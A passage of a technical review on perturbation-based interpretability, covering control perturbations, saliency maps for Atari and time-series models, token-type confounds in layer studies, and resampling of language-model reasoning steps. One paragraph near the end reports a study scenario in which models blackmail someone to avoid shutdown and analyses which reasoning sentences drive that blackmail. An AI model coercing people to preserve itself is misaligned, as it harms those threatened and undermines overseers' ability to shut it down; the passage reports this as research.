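| Random heads outside the group | Other heads would have the same effect | Only if they come from the same layers and act at the same positions |
| Donor from another item | Any activation of this kind would have the same effect here | Yes |
| Donor with the same rule but different tokens | The effect depends on the particular tokens | Yes |
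| Random sign flips | The average effect is zero | It has no control perturbation |
| Randomized network | The method would find this without any learning | No |
| Network trained on another task | Training on any task would produce this | No |
| Shuffled outcomes | The features are unrelated to the outcome | No |
| Shuffled grid values | The quantity has no spatial order | No |

When donors have different tokens, the hypothesis fails if the effect survives the change, as it did in Llama. Most of the other controls work the opposite way.

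### A reporting pipeline

*Dead Salmons* proposes a sequence of steps for studies that explain a network. Researchers would first define the behavior and inputs to explain, the questions the explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation they allow and the measure of error. They would then report how much error remains in the best explanation and whether other explanations fit equally well. If several do, they would report all of them. Next, they would measure how much the result varies with random seeds, data sets and methods, and test it against explicit nulls. Finally, they would state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

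The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. It also warns that a null cannot solve every problem. If two pathways can each produce the same answer, a circuit based on either may beat every randomized network, and more controls will not show which explanation is right. More targeted interventions, such as disabling one pathway at a time, might show this.

The pipeline needs a more specific requirement for perturbation experiments. It requires explicit nulls but doesn't specify which ones, and most of those it names change the network or the labels. A study could follow every step using 100 randomized networks as the null, yet perturb the trained model only at the tested component. To estimate fragility, the study would also need control perturbations in the trained model, on the same prompts and at the same positions.

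## Fragile time steps in agents and time series

A network that plays a video game or monitors a patient produces a new output at every time step, and some of these outputs are much easier to change than others. Suppose an agent, a network that chooses actions, scores "left" 0.1 logits above "right" at one step and 4 logits above it at another. If control perturbations change this lead by normally distributed amounts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they reverse the choice about 46% of the time at the first step and 0.003% of the time at the second. Almost any feature can seem to decide the action at the first step, so a feature's score there is weak evidence of importance compared with a score from the second.

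### Blurring the game screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that had learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with rewards. At each step the agent computes one logit per action and an estimate of the value, the reward it can expect from there on. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small area around pixel (i, j) of the current frame and calculated

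S(t, i, j) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

where zₐ is the logit of action a on the original frame and z′ₐ is the same logit after the blur. A second map uses the squared change in the value estimate.

In Pong, the map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle while the ball approached. Once the agent played a shot that its opponent could not return, the map highlighted only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves against a predictable opponent. In Breakout, the value map was faint at first, but 20 frames later it highlighted the part of the wall where the agent was digging a tunnel.

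These observations compare frames, but the score does not control for differences between them. Because it squares the change, doubling the gain at a frame quadruples every score in that frame's map. A region that was always the most influential could become visible only because the value estimate became easier to disturb. The formula also counts changes that cannot affect the agent's choice of action. If a blur raises all the logits of a six-action agent by 1, the action probabilities stay the same, but the score is 3.

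A fair control would have to change the frame as much as the tested blur does. Blurs at other locations in the frame often don't, because much of an Atari frame is plain background, and blurring a plain area changes no pixels.

### Comparing the chosen action with the others

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) addressed the problem of changes that affect all actions. In one of its chess positions, the best move uses a bishop to trap black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it lowers the expected reward of every move, so earlier methods highlight it.

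Their method, SARFA, works with Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. A softmax over the Q-values gives each action a share P(s, a). If â is the chosen action and s′ the perturbed state, SARFA calculates

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Δp measures specificity, the drop in the chosen action's share. D is the KL divergence between the shares of the remaining actions after and before the perturbation. K measures relevance and falls when the perturbation changes the relative shares of those actions. The final score S is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is low if either is low.

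Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so the agent chooses the first. The last column shows the result of applying Greydanus and colleagues' squared-change formula to the same Q-values.

| Perturbation | New Q-values | Δp | K | SARFA | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every action by 2 | 0, −1, −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Lowers only the chosen action by 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
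| Raises only the runner-up by 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 2 |

SARFA gives a score of zero to the uniform shift, which has the largest squared change. The relevance term works less well. Puri and colleagues want a low score for a feature whose removal only makes another action better, but in the example such a feature scores 0.55, almost as much as one that supports the chosen action. If the runner-up action's value rose by 5 instead of 2, the score would increase to 0.70.

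SARFA scores also still reflect the fragility of near-ties. With two actions, a perturbation that lowers the chosen action's Q-value by 1 scores 0.38 if that action originally led by 0.1, and 0.06 if it led by 4. SARFA compares one perturbation's effects on different actions, but identifying a specific effect requires comparing different perturbations. Multiplying all rewards by ten also changes every SARFA score, because it makes the Q-value gaps in the softmax ten times as large, even though the best action stays the same.

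Puri and colleagues tested the maps by giving 40 chess players 15 puzzles. The players solved 72.4% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 56.7% with no map, 40.8% with maps from the squared-change method, and 24.6% with maps of the plain drop in the chosen action's Q-value. SARFA also best matched the pieces that three expert players had marked as important in 100 puzzles. These results show that SARFA highlights pieces people find useful, but those may not be the pieces that determined the agent's move.

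### Five methods on four games

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested saliency maps against the agents they were meant to explain. They compared SARFA, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, occlusion, RISE and LIME on agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states per game.

Their first test randomized the agents' weights layer by layer, starting with the output layer. Randomizing the output layer changed the blur method's maps little, although that layer has the most direct influence on the action. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps depend far more on the output layer, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of scores that combine all actions.

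Huber and colleagues also ran an insertion test, uncovering 84 pixels at a time and measuring the area under the resulting curve. They ran it from black frames and from random noise, with the Q-value and the advantage as readouts. The Q-value largely reflects how good the state is, and the advantage is the Q-value of the chosen action minus the value of the state. These are the mean areas for Pac-Man.

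| Map | Readout | Starting from black | Starting from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with gray patches | Q-value | Similar to a random map | 2.98 |
| Random map | Q-value | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA with black patches | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurring | Advantage | Similar to a random map | 1.12 |
| Random map | Advantage | 0.06 | −0.22 |

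Random maps beat every method on Frostbite and Space Invaders when the test used noise and measured the advantage. Huber and colleagues then ran extra tests with gray patches and blurring. Occlusion with black patches did far better than a random map when the test also used black, but worse when it used noise. They conclude that each map reflects the agent's sensitivity to one type of perturbation.

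SARFA did best on the advantage in three of the four games when the test used black, while occlusion and RISE were better suited to the Q-value. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the game's score display, which the other methods regularly did. This would be expected if SARFA removes uniform shifts, since the display indicates how well the game is going but is little help in choosing the next move. However, the benchmark may have tested a different score if its code follows its appendix, which defines K as the divergence D itself instead of 1/(1 + D). That definition would reward effects on other actions.

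Huber and colleagues also had to make time steps comparable, because the Pac-Man agent's Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. They tried rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1, dividing it by the output on the original frame, and leaving it unchanged, then chose the option with the smallest standard deviation across 1,000 states. That meant dividing by the original output for Q-values and not normalizing for the advantage. Rescaling from 0 to 1 gave the largest spread. It divides by the gap between the original and fully perturbed outputs, so a state where that gap is tiny gets a very large score.

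A small spread does not prove that a normalization has removed fragility. Dividing by the original output corrects for the size of the Q-value, but two states with equal Q-values can still differ in how strongly they respond to noise. The random maps provide a control, but the benchmark reports only averages over all states, so readers cannot tell at which steps a map did better than chance.

### Later work on agents

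Other methods for agents correct for the size of the perturbation or average over many frames. In *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) divide the change in the action by the size of the change in the feature. Their score includes effects through other features and from earlier steps, such as the influence of yesterday's humidity on today's irrigation. As with other methods that divide by length, the gain remains in the score. A small perturbation may also leave a discrete action unchanged, which gives a relevant feature a score of zero. To avoid this, they offer a version based on Q-values, but they note that it also assigns importance to features that raise or lower the value of every action equally.

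*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents the blur method, SARFA and the Atari benchmark as the main work on perturbation maps for agents. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues add controls to the study as a whole, partly in response to an earlier finding that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims they based on such maps. They add up the saliency of each object, such as the ball or a paddle, and average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They then compare agents that differ in one respect, such as the reward, check the result against the agents' behavior, and repeat the comparison with other saliency methods.

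Using the same frames for every agent controls for differences in the images but not in fragility, because one agent may be close to a tie on a frame where another is not. A few very sensitive frames can also dominate an average of raw scores. Dividing each object's saliency by the frame's total before averaging would give every frame equal weight, but frames with almost no response would then contribute mostly noise.

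### The shift from one prediction to the next

Time-series models receive several new measurements at each step and update a prediction, such as a patient's risk of death. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced a method called FIT that scores a measurement by how much of the latest update it explains:

I(S, t) = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) − KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

Here pₜ is the prediction from all measurements up to time t, pₜ₋₁ is the prediction from measurements up to the previous step, and qₜ is the prediction from those earlier measurements plus the new value of feature S alone. FIT calculates qₜ by averaging the model's predictions over plausible values of the other features, which a separate generator network draws. The score is the total shift in the prediction minus the part that the new value of S doesn't explain.

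Suppose the predicted risk rises from 20% to 80%, and the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 60%. The total shift is 0.83 and the unexplained part is 0.09, so heart rate scores the difference, 0.74. At another step, the risk rises from 45% to 55% and heart rate explains the whole rise, but it scores only 0.02 because a feature can't score more than the total shift. Dividing each score by the total shift would give 89% and 100%, which are easier to compare, but the ratio becomes unstable when the prediction barely changes.

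FIT accounts for how much the prediction moved, but it does not test whether any ordinary new value would have moved it as much. If a model is so sensitive at one step that random variation in heart rate shifts the predicted risk by 60 points, FIT gives heart rate full credit for the shift. That correctly describes the update, but heart rate may be no more important at that step than at others.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on artificial data in which the important features were known. In the State data, the outcome depended on a different feature in each of two hidden states. FIT had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.171, where 1 is perfect, while no other method exceeded 0.041. However, the labels favored FIT because they marked a feature as important only at the moment the state changed, even though the outcome depended on that feature throughout the state. Gradient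 methods that highlighted the right feature at every step were therefore penalized.

On simpler data, in which a spike in one of three features changed the label, FIT scored 0.866, while a method that replaced each value with a random one from the same feature scored 0.932. On intensive-care records, removing the 50 measurements that FIT ranked highest for each patient worsened a mortality model's predictions the most, but for a model that predicted treatments, removing the measurements ranked highest by several other methods worsened predictions more.

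### Multiplying by the sensitivity of the step

For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated 70 artificial data sets in which they knew which features carried information and when. Most saliency methods identified the right time steps but marked nearly every feature in them as important. In many cases the maps were hardly better than a random ranking. One would expect this pattern if the score at each step mostly measured that step's sensitivity.

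Their remedy, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, first sets all features at one step to zero and adds up the absolute changes in the saliency map. This sum is the step's time relevance. If it exceeds a threshold, the method sets one feature at a time to zero and computes each feature's relevance the same way. The final score is time relevance multiplied by feature relevance.

Multiplying by time relevance keeps the step's fragility in the score. If two steps have time relevances of 10 and 2, and a feature has a relevance of 0.5 at both, its scores are 5 and 1. The difference comes entirely from how strongly the map reacts to any masking at each step. Within a single step, the time factor is the same for every feature, so it cannot change their order. The method is therefore safer for ranking features at one moment than for comparing moments.

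Applying the rescaling to plain gradients in a convolutional network raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on one data set and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. Multiplying by sensitivity helped because the sensitive steps in these data were generally the informative ones. A harder test would include steps where the network reacts strongly to any change but receives no useful information.

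### Delayed effects

FIT relates each measurement only to the prediction at the same step, so it can miss delayed effects. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* by delaying the label change in the spike data by two steps, which cut FIT's score from 0.803 to 0.002. The prediction has not yet changed when the spike arrives, so there is no change for FIT to attribute to it.

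Their own method, WinIT, measures the effect of a value at step a on the prediction at a later step b. Removing that value alone is not enough, because later values of the same feature may carry the same information. WinIT therefore compares two removals:

I(S, a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

The term i(a, b) is the change in the prediction at step b when a generator replaces every value of feature S from step a to step b. In the other term, the replacement starts one step later. If replacing the spike and everything after it changes the prediction by 0.8, and replacing only the later values changes it by 0.1, the spike scores 0.7. WinIT then averages over a window of later predictions. With a window of ten steps, it scored 0.996 on the delayed spikes.

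The subtraction partly controls for fragility. If the prediction at step b is so fragile that any replacement moves it by 0.3, that 0.3 appears in both terms and cancels. But the result, like any difference score, still grows with the gain. When a and b are the same step, WinIT uses the raw effect without subtraction. A few very fragile predictions can also dominate the average over the window.

On the intensive-care data, removing the 50 values that WinIT ranked highest for each patient lowered the mortality model's area under the ROC curve by 0.099. Dynamask, which learns a mask for the whole series, came next with a drop of 0.082, followed by FIT with 0.073. Removing a value in this test also overwrites every later value of that feature, so methods that select early values remove more data. Leung and colleagues therefore repeated the test with roughly the same number of overwritten values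 for each method. WinIT still came first, but the order of gradient methods and other removal methods changed.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied 14 methods to a network that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes. For the two patients they examined, the maps from gradient, occlusion and ablation methods differed sharply between neighboring steps, even though both patients were already in circulatory failure. FIT's scores also changed abruptly. They treat this as a failure because a patient's condition should change little in five minutes.

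That expectation is about the patient, but the maps describe the model, which may actually respond differently five minutes later. Control perturbations at both steps would help show whether the whole step's sensitivity or a particular feature's role had changed. Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks that favor smooth changes over time. These masks are easier to read, but they can hide a real change in what the model uses.

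*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests FIT, WinIT and Dynamask on three small models with known formulas. An earlier value directly affects the forecast in only one of them. FIT and WinIT gave that value a score of 0 in all three models, and Dynamask gave it only 0.01 in the model where it had a direct effect. The paper concludes that these methods err towards missing effects and considers them the most promising starting point. However, a method that always returned 0 would have matched FIT and WinIT on this test, so their correct zeros are weak evidence that they avoid false positives.

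*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026) monitors data centers with a method that explains the difference between two predictions instead of each prediction alone. The method decides when to compute a new explanation and marks any explanation it reuses as reused. Like FIT, it explains a change in the prediction but does not establish how much the prediction would have changed under ordinary variation.

### A null distribution at each step

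| Method | What it compares the effect with at each step |
|---|---|
| Blur saliency | Nothing |
| SARFA | The same perturbation's effect on other actions |
| FIT | The total shift in the prediction since the previous step |
| Temporal Saliency Rescaling | Nothing, and it multiplies by the step's sensitivity |
| WinIT | A removal of the same feature that starts one step later |

WinIT comes closest to estimating a specific effect, because only it subtracts the effect of another perturbation on the same prediction. But its control perturbs the same feature, so the score separates a value's effect from that of the feature's later values and does not show whether the feature matters more than others. None of the five methods uses a null distribution at each step. Tonekaboni and colleagues mention a method that comes closer, proposed by Burns, Thomason and Tansey in 2019, which replaces features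 with plausible alternatives and tests whether the change in output is statistically significant.

Researchers could often build such a null from runs they already make. Occluding a patient record replaces every feature at every step, so the effects of the other features at the same step can serve as controls. Researchers could then report any of the four corrected scores for that step. With 231 features, as in the circulatory failure data, the smallest possible p-value is 1/231, or 0.004. The replacements would need to be of similar size across features, for example in standard deviations. If many features matter at the same step, each would look ordinary compared with the others.

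As with attention heads, the p-value is valid only for a feature the researcher chose in advance. To test whether any of the 231 features stands out, the researcher would need a null distribution for the largest effect at that step, for instance from many records in which the generator has redrawn all the new values.

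## Fragile positions in language-model text

A language model produces one output per step, and the context nearly determines some of them. After "The Colosseum is in the city", nearly any model continues with "of", but dozens of words could start the next sentence. An average over a whole text mixes both kinds of position, and so does a comparison between two sentences of a model's reasoning.

### Settled and open continuations

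The softmax explains part of the difference, because the same loss of logit lead changes a near-tie far more than an almost certain prediction.

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, examined which tokens' log-probabilities shift easily. They collected 400 written solutions to 100 math problems, kept the text fixed and remeasured each token's log-probability after adding a verdict to the prompt. One verdict called the solution correct and brilliant, and the other called it wrong and terrible. Between 82% and 85% of tokens hardly shifted under either verdict. Among the 8% to 10% that shifted under both, 91% to 96% shifted in the same direction both times.

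Each verdict is a control for the other. If a token responds to the content of the verdict, its shift should reverse when the verdict does. Most shifts did not reverse, so they probably reflect sensitivity to any added comment of this kind. Large shifts were common on "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", which another connecting word could easily replace, while digits and signs such as "=" mostly changed little. The kind of token only roughly predicts the size of the shift. Under the favorable verdict, the log-probability of "The" rose sharply 8,328 times but hardly changed 66,152 times.

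### An apparent early-layer specialization

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* that differences between kinds of token can produce a false finding about a model's layers. They examined a common type of claim, that early layers matter more for mathematics than for prose. Their math text was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions, and their prose was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

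They disturbed either the first or the last third of the layers. Each disturbed layer's output became a blend of 80% of its normal value and 20% of the average at that position across the same collection of texts. Damage is the resulting loss of accuracy, and the measure of specialization is

interaction = (early damage on math − early damage on prose) − (late damage on math − late damage on prose)

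A positive value seems to mean that the early layers are especially important for math.

Li and colleagues checked whether the model's top prediction matched the target token, which is the token three places past the visible text. For example, if the visible text ends in "The" and the solution continues with "answer is 9", the target is the space before the 9, which is a separate token.

| Target tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
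|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Numbers | −0.018 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 | −0.198 | −0.035 |
| Function words | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The effect over all targets was positive in all five models tested, which would normally count as a successful replication. But in the three models in the table, only whitespace targets had a positive interaction. Excluding whitespace targets changed the effect for Qwen2.5-7B from +0.025 to −0.025.

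### Why blending produced spaces

The positive number comes from the late layers. When Li and colleagues blended these layers in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's top prediction was a space at about 70% of positions in the math solutions, up from 9%. It predicted a space just as often when the target was something else. Predicting spaces more often raised accuracy on targets that were spaces from about 2% to at least 79% in all three models. On Wikitext, the blended Qwen model predicted a space at only 12% of positions, and its most common prediction was "and".

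Late damage on math spaces is therefore strongly negative, and subtracting it makes the interaction positive. The late layers contributed +0.619 to Qwen's whitespace interaction of +0.518, and the early layers contributed −0.101. This result is not evidence that the early layers specialize in math.

Whitespace makes up 8.1% of Qwen's targets in the math solutions and 2.5% in the articles. This difference explains little of the effect by itself. It adds only 0.006 in Qwen and slightly lowers the effect in the other two models. If both texts had the math solutions' mixture of targets, Qwen's interaction would still be +0.021. The mixture probably matters more through the default prediction, because a space is the most common target in the math solutions and late blending makes the model predict a space almost regardless of context.

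For the same reason, matching the mixture does not always remove the effect. When both texts had Wikitext's mixture, the interaction fell to −0.012 in Qwen and Llama but stayed at +0.007 in Gemma, where the few remaining spaces still outweighed everything else. Leaving out whitespace is therefore a more decisive check than matching the mixture.

When Li and colleagues matched the size of the perturbations across the two texts, the interaction over all targets was still +0.027 in Qwen and +0.040 in the other two models. The whitespace effect also remained when they matched positions within the text, and when they looked only at spaces at least 17 tokens from the final answer.

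Blending in activations from another text in the same collection, instead of the average, removed the large effect, leaving Qwen's whitespace interaction at −0.013. The effect is therefore specific to blending with an average and does not result from disturbing the late layers in general.

The three-token offset also limits how far the example applies. Models are trained to predict the next token, so the undisturbed model's prediction rarely matches a space three places ahead, which leaves a lot of room for accidental gains. When the target was the next token, averaging gave a whitespace interaction of −0.149 in Qwen and a little over +0.2 in the other two models.

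### Screening texts and reporting targets

Li and colleagues propose a screen that needs only the tokenizers. A pair of texts is high-risk if three conditions hold:

- whitespace makes up at least 4.5 percentage points more of the targets in the first text than in the second;
- its tokens are at least half a character shorter on average;
- the two mixtures of target types differ by at least 0.01 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

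A pair is low-risk if its whitespace shares differ by at most 2 percentage points and its average token lengths differ by at most 0.35 characters. Intermediate pairs are medium-risk or ambiguous. Source code gets a separate label because line breaks and indentation are part of its structure.

They then tested the screen on pairs they had labeled in advance. All 15 combinations of a model with a high- or low-risk pair fell in the range predicted for their label. Across the high- and medium-risk pairs, including those used to develop the screen, 14 combinations had a positive interaction over all targets, and leaving out whitespace made all 14 interactions negative. Among the other pairs, the interaction changed from positive to negative in only two of ten cases.

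Every high-risk pair used GSM8K as its math text, so the evidence for the high-risk label is narrower than it appears from these counts. Li and colleagues call the test exploratory because they chose the criteria for a correct prediction after seeing the results for the pairs they used to develop the screen.

Their reporting protocol applies to any study that compares layers across different texts:

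- Record the exact target token next to every score.
- Report each text's mixture of target types and its average number of characters per token.
- Give the effect separately for whitespace, content words, numbers, punctuation and function words, with the number of cases and the uncertainty.
- Report the effect without whitespace and with the same mixture for both texts.
- Split any remaining positive effect by whether the undisturbed model predicted the target correctly.
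- Explain what whitespace and punctuation do in formats such as code and tables.

Most of this needs no further model runs, since the experiment has already produced the predictions.

### Targets the model already predicts

The fifth item in the protocol comes from a separate result. When Li and colleagues scored the next token and blended in activations from another text, content words had a positive interaction (+0.009 to +0.015) in all five models of a second set. These targets were all words, so whitespace could not be the cause.

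The undisturbed models, however, correctly predicted many more of the content words in the math solutions than in the articles. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got 88% right in the solutions and 39% in the articles. Disturbing the early layers made 91% to 94% of the correct predictions wrong, depending on the model and text, and disturbing the late layers made 86% to 92% wrong. Almost no wrong predictions became correct.

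The difference in baseline accuracy, 88% on math and 39% on prose, can produce an interaction even if the layers affect both texts in the same way. Suppose that disturbing the early layers removes 93% of correct predictions in each text, and disturbing the late layers removes 91%. The early disturbance then lowers accuracy more than the late one by 2% of 88%, or 1.76 percentage points, on math and by 2% of 39%, or 0.78 points, on prose. The resulting interaction is +0.0098, close to the +0.0103 measured in Qwen.

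Li and colleagues therefore computed the interaction separately for words that the undisturbed model got right and wrong, and combined the two using the articles' proportions. In all five models, the result was between −0.003 and +0.003 and not significantly different from zero. Some smaller effects remained, including one for numbers in Llama and Gemma. The disturbance also destroys about nine in ten correct predictions wherever it is applied, which makes it poorly suited to locating a specialized layer.

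### Resampling a reasoning step

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers often want to know which sentences mattered. One method is to cut the text at a sentence and have the model continue from there many times. Each continuation is called a rollout. Earlier work did this at fork tokens, which are single tokens where the text can branch towards different answers.

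Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the idea to whole sentences. Let p(A) be the distribution of final answers when the rollouts keep sentence S, and p(A′) the distribution when the model writes a new sentence T in its place and continues from there. They define

resampling importance = KL(p(A′) ‖ p(A))

counterfactual importance = KL(p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A))

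The second measure uses only the rollouts in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. A separate model converts both sentences to vectors, and the new sentence counts as different if the vectors' cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the data.

Resampling importance is distorted for sentences that the earlier text makes almost certain. Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time after sentence S and 30% of the time after a different sentence. If S is removed and the model continues from the earlier text, it writes something equivalent to S in 95% of rollouts, so it still answers correctly 87% of the time. The resampling importance of S is then only about 0.005, while its counterfactual importance is 1.03.

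With 100 rollouts on each side, sampling noise alone gives two identical distributions over two answers an average KL divergence of about 0.01, so the first measure could not detect this sentence's effect. The noise grows to about 0.09 with ten plausible answers. This may be one reason Bogdan and colleagues warn that resampling can also overstate the importance of sentences that keep reappearing in similar form.

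The second measure has the opposite weakness. In the example, only about five of the 100 rollouts contain a different sentence, so the 30% estimate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts differ.

They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, on ten difficult math questions that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each question they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence up to the point where the answer had become almost certain. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance than those that recalled facts or calculated. They found the same pattern in a smaller Llama-based model.

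Interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer immediately changed the ranking. By that measure, calculations mattered most. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until one sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first. Accuracy rose sharply at this sentence under resampling but not under forced answering, because the model still had to do the calculations that the plan led to.

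Bogdan and colleagues also looked for attention heads that focus on a few particular sentences, and tested them against other heads from the same layers. Removing 512 of these focused heads, out of 1,920 heads in total, lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%. Removing 512 control heads lowered it to 37.3%. The raw effect is therefore 36.4 percentage points, but the specific effect, measured against the controls, is only 9.6. In some late layers, too few other heads were left for a random choice, so the controls there were the least focused heads and partly overlapped with the tested ones.

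### How much a step's baseline varies

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(same final answer | text including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)

Each probability estimate uses 50 rollouts. If the true probability is 50% both before and after a step, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 10 percentage points. At 98%, the standard error is 2.8 points. A 10-point change could therefore easily be noise when the true probability is near 50%, but it would be strong evidence of a real change when the probability is near 0% or 100%.

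A long solution has hundreds of steps, so testing each one separately would produce many false positives. Du and colleagues instead treat the probability as a series of flat stretches separated by jumps. They set their method to give a false alarm on 2% of simulated series with no jumps, and they call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that its jump exceeds 10 points. Only 1.8% of a small Qwen model's steps on the main math test set met this standard.

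Similarly worded remarks can have very different effects on a model's final answer. In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, first in setting up the problem and later in placing a point. The first remark did not change the probability of its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

The context can also determine the answer before the reasoning begins. On questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. After Du and colleagues added a hint to the prompt, 95% of answers agreed with the hint and only 15% of responses contained a consequential step.

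Du and colleagues object that the KL measures in *Thought Anchors* do not show whether a step moves the model towards its answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate these measures. Advantage avoids both problems, but it gives a forced step a score near zero even when the answer logically depends on that step. Du and colleagues accept this because the model would have written such a step anyway.

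Advantage is close to the difference score defined earlier, and its controls are the sentences that the model would otherwise have written. But fifty rollouts do not show how much those alternatives differ in their effects, because each new sentence leads to only one final answer. If a typical alternative moves the probability by 20 points in either direction, an advantage of 20 points is unremarkable. Estimating this spread would require several alternative sentences with many rollouts from each.

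### Placebo edits

A placebo edit is an irrelevant change of the same size and at the same step as the edit being tested. It would show how much of the tested edit's effect comes from disturbing the text at that point. Such placebos seem rare in 2025 and 2026 work on reasoning steps, although several studies have related controls.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, identified reasoning steps that a model wrote after its internal activations already favored the correct answer. Replacing the text of these steps with unrelated donor text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these late steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Because these comparisons apply the same edit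 to different steps, they show that some steps are less fragile than others, but they cannot separate the effect of losing a step's content from the disturbance of replacing it.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) used a placebo for a whole prompt. It tested models that see several candidate solutions before answering, a setup that can lower their accuracy. Solutions to unrelated problems reproduced much of the loss, and the difference between relevant and unrelated solutions was not statistically significant. But the unrelated text was not neutral, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers under the placebo matched an answer in one of the unrelated solutions. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from spoofing.

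A stated answer can strongly affect a model's output even when the reasoning stays the same. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) added one final sentence to unchanged reasoning steps. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 56.7% when that sentence gave the correct answer, but fell to zero when it gave a wrong one, which the model repeated in 61.7% of cases. An edit that changes such a sentence can therefore make the whole chain of reasoning look important.

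Most edits to a single reasoning step have the opposite problem of changing too little. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tested four kinds of intervention on one step at a time, including deletion, and the vast majority of interventions had no meaningful effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy in the reasoning, which lets the model recover the answer from other steps.

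In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured one form of this recovery. They resampled until the content of a removed sentence no longer reappeared later in the text, then compared the outcomes. In a scenario where models could blackmail someone to avoid shutdown, the simple counterfactual measure gave all kinds of sentence similar importance. After the stricter removal, sentences containing plans for the blackmail stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

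The origin of the inserted text also mattered. Sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns hardly changed the rate of blackmail if they came from a person, another model, or the same model in a different context. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. A handwritten placebo could therefore make a step look less fragile than it is, because text that does not fit the context may have little effect on the model's output.

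A suitable placebo for the plan to convert 66666 to decimal would be a remark of similar length that the model might make at that point, but that neither changes the plan nor states an answer. Running many rollouts with each of several such remarks would give a null distribution for that step.

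## When importance and fragility coincide or come apart

Some parts of a model are both essential and easy to disturb, while others are essential even though removing them changes almost nothing, so control perturbations do not determine whether a component matters.

### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a very small set of neurons that all of a model's abilities depend on. They use "neuron" broadly, for one row or column of any weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks. They gave each model four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a math problem in Chinese. They selected the neurons that were among the most active in their matrix on all four prompts, then set more and more of them to zero until the model collapsed. They call the resulting set keystone neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 90, or 0.0072%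 of its neurons.

The table gives this model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many subjects, and MATH500, a set of competition math problems.

| Intervention | Neurons | MMLU | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.713 | 0.496 |
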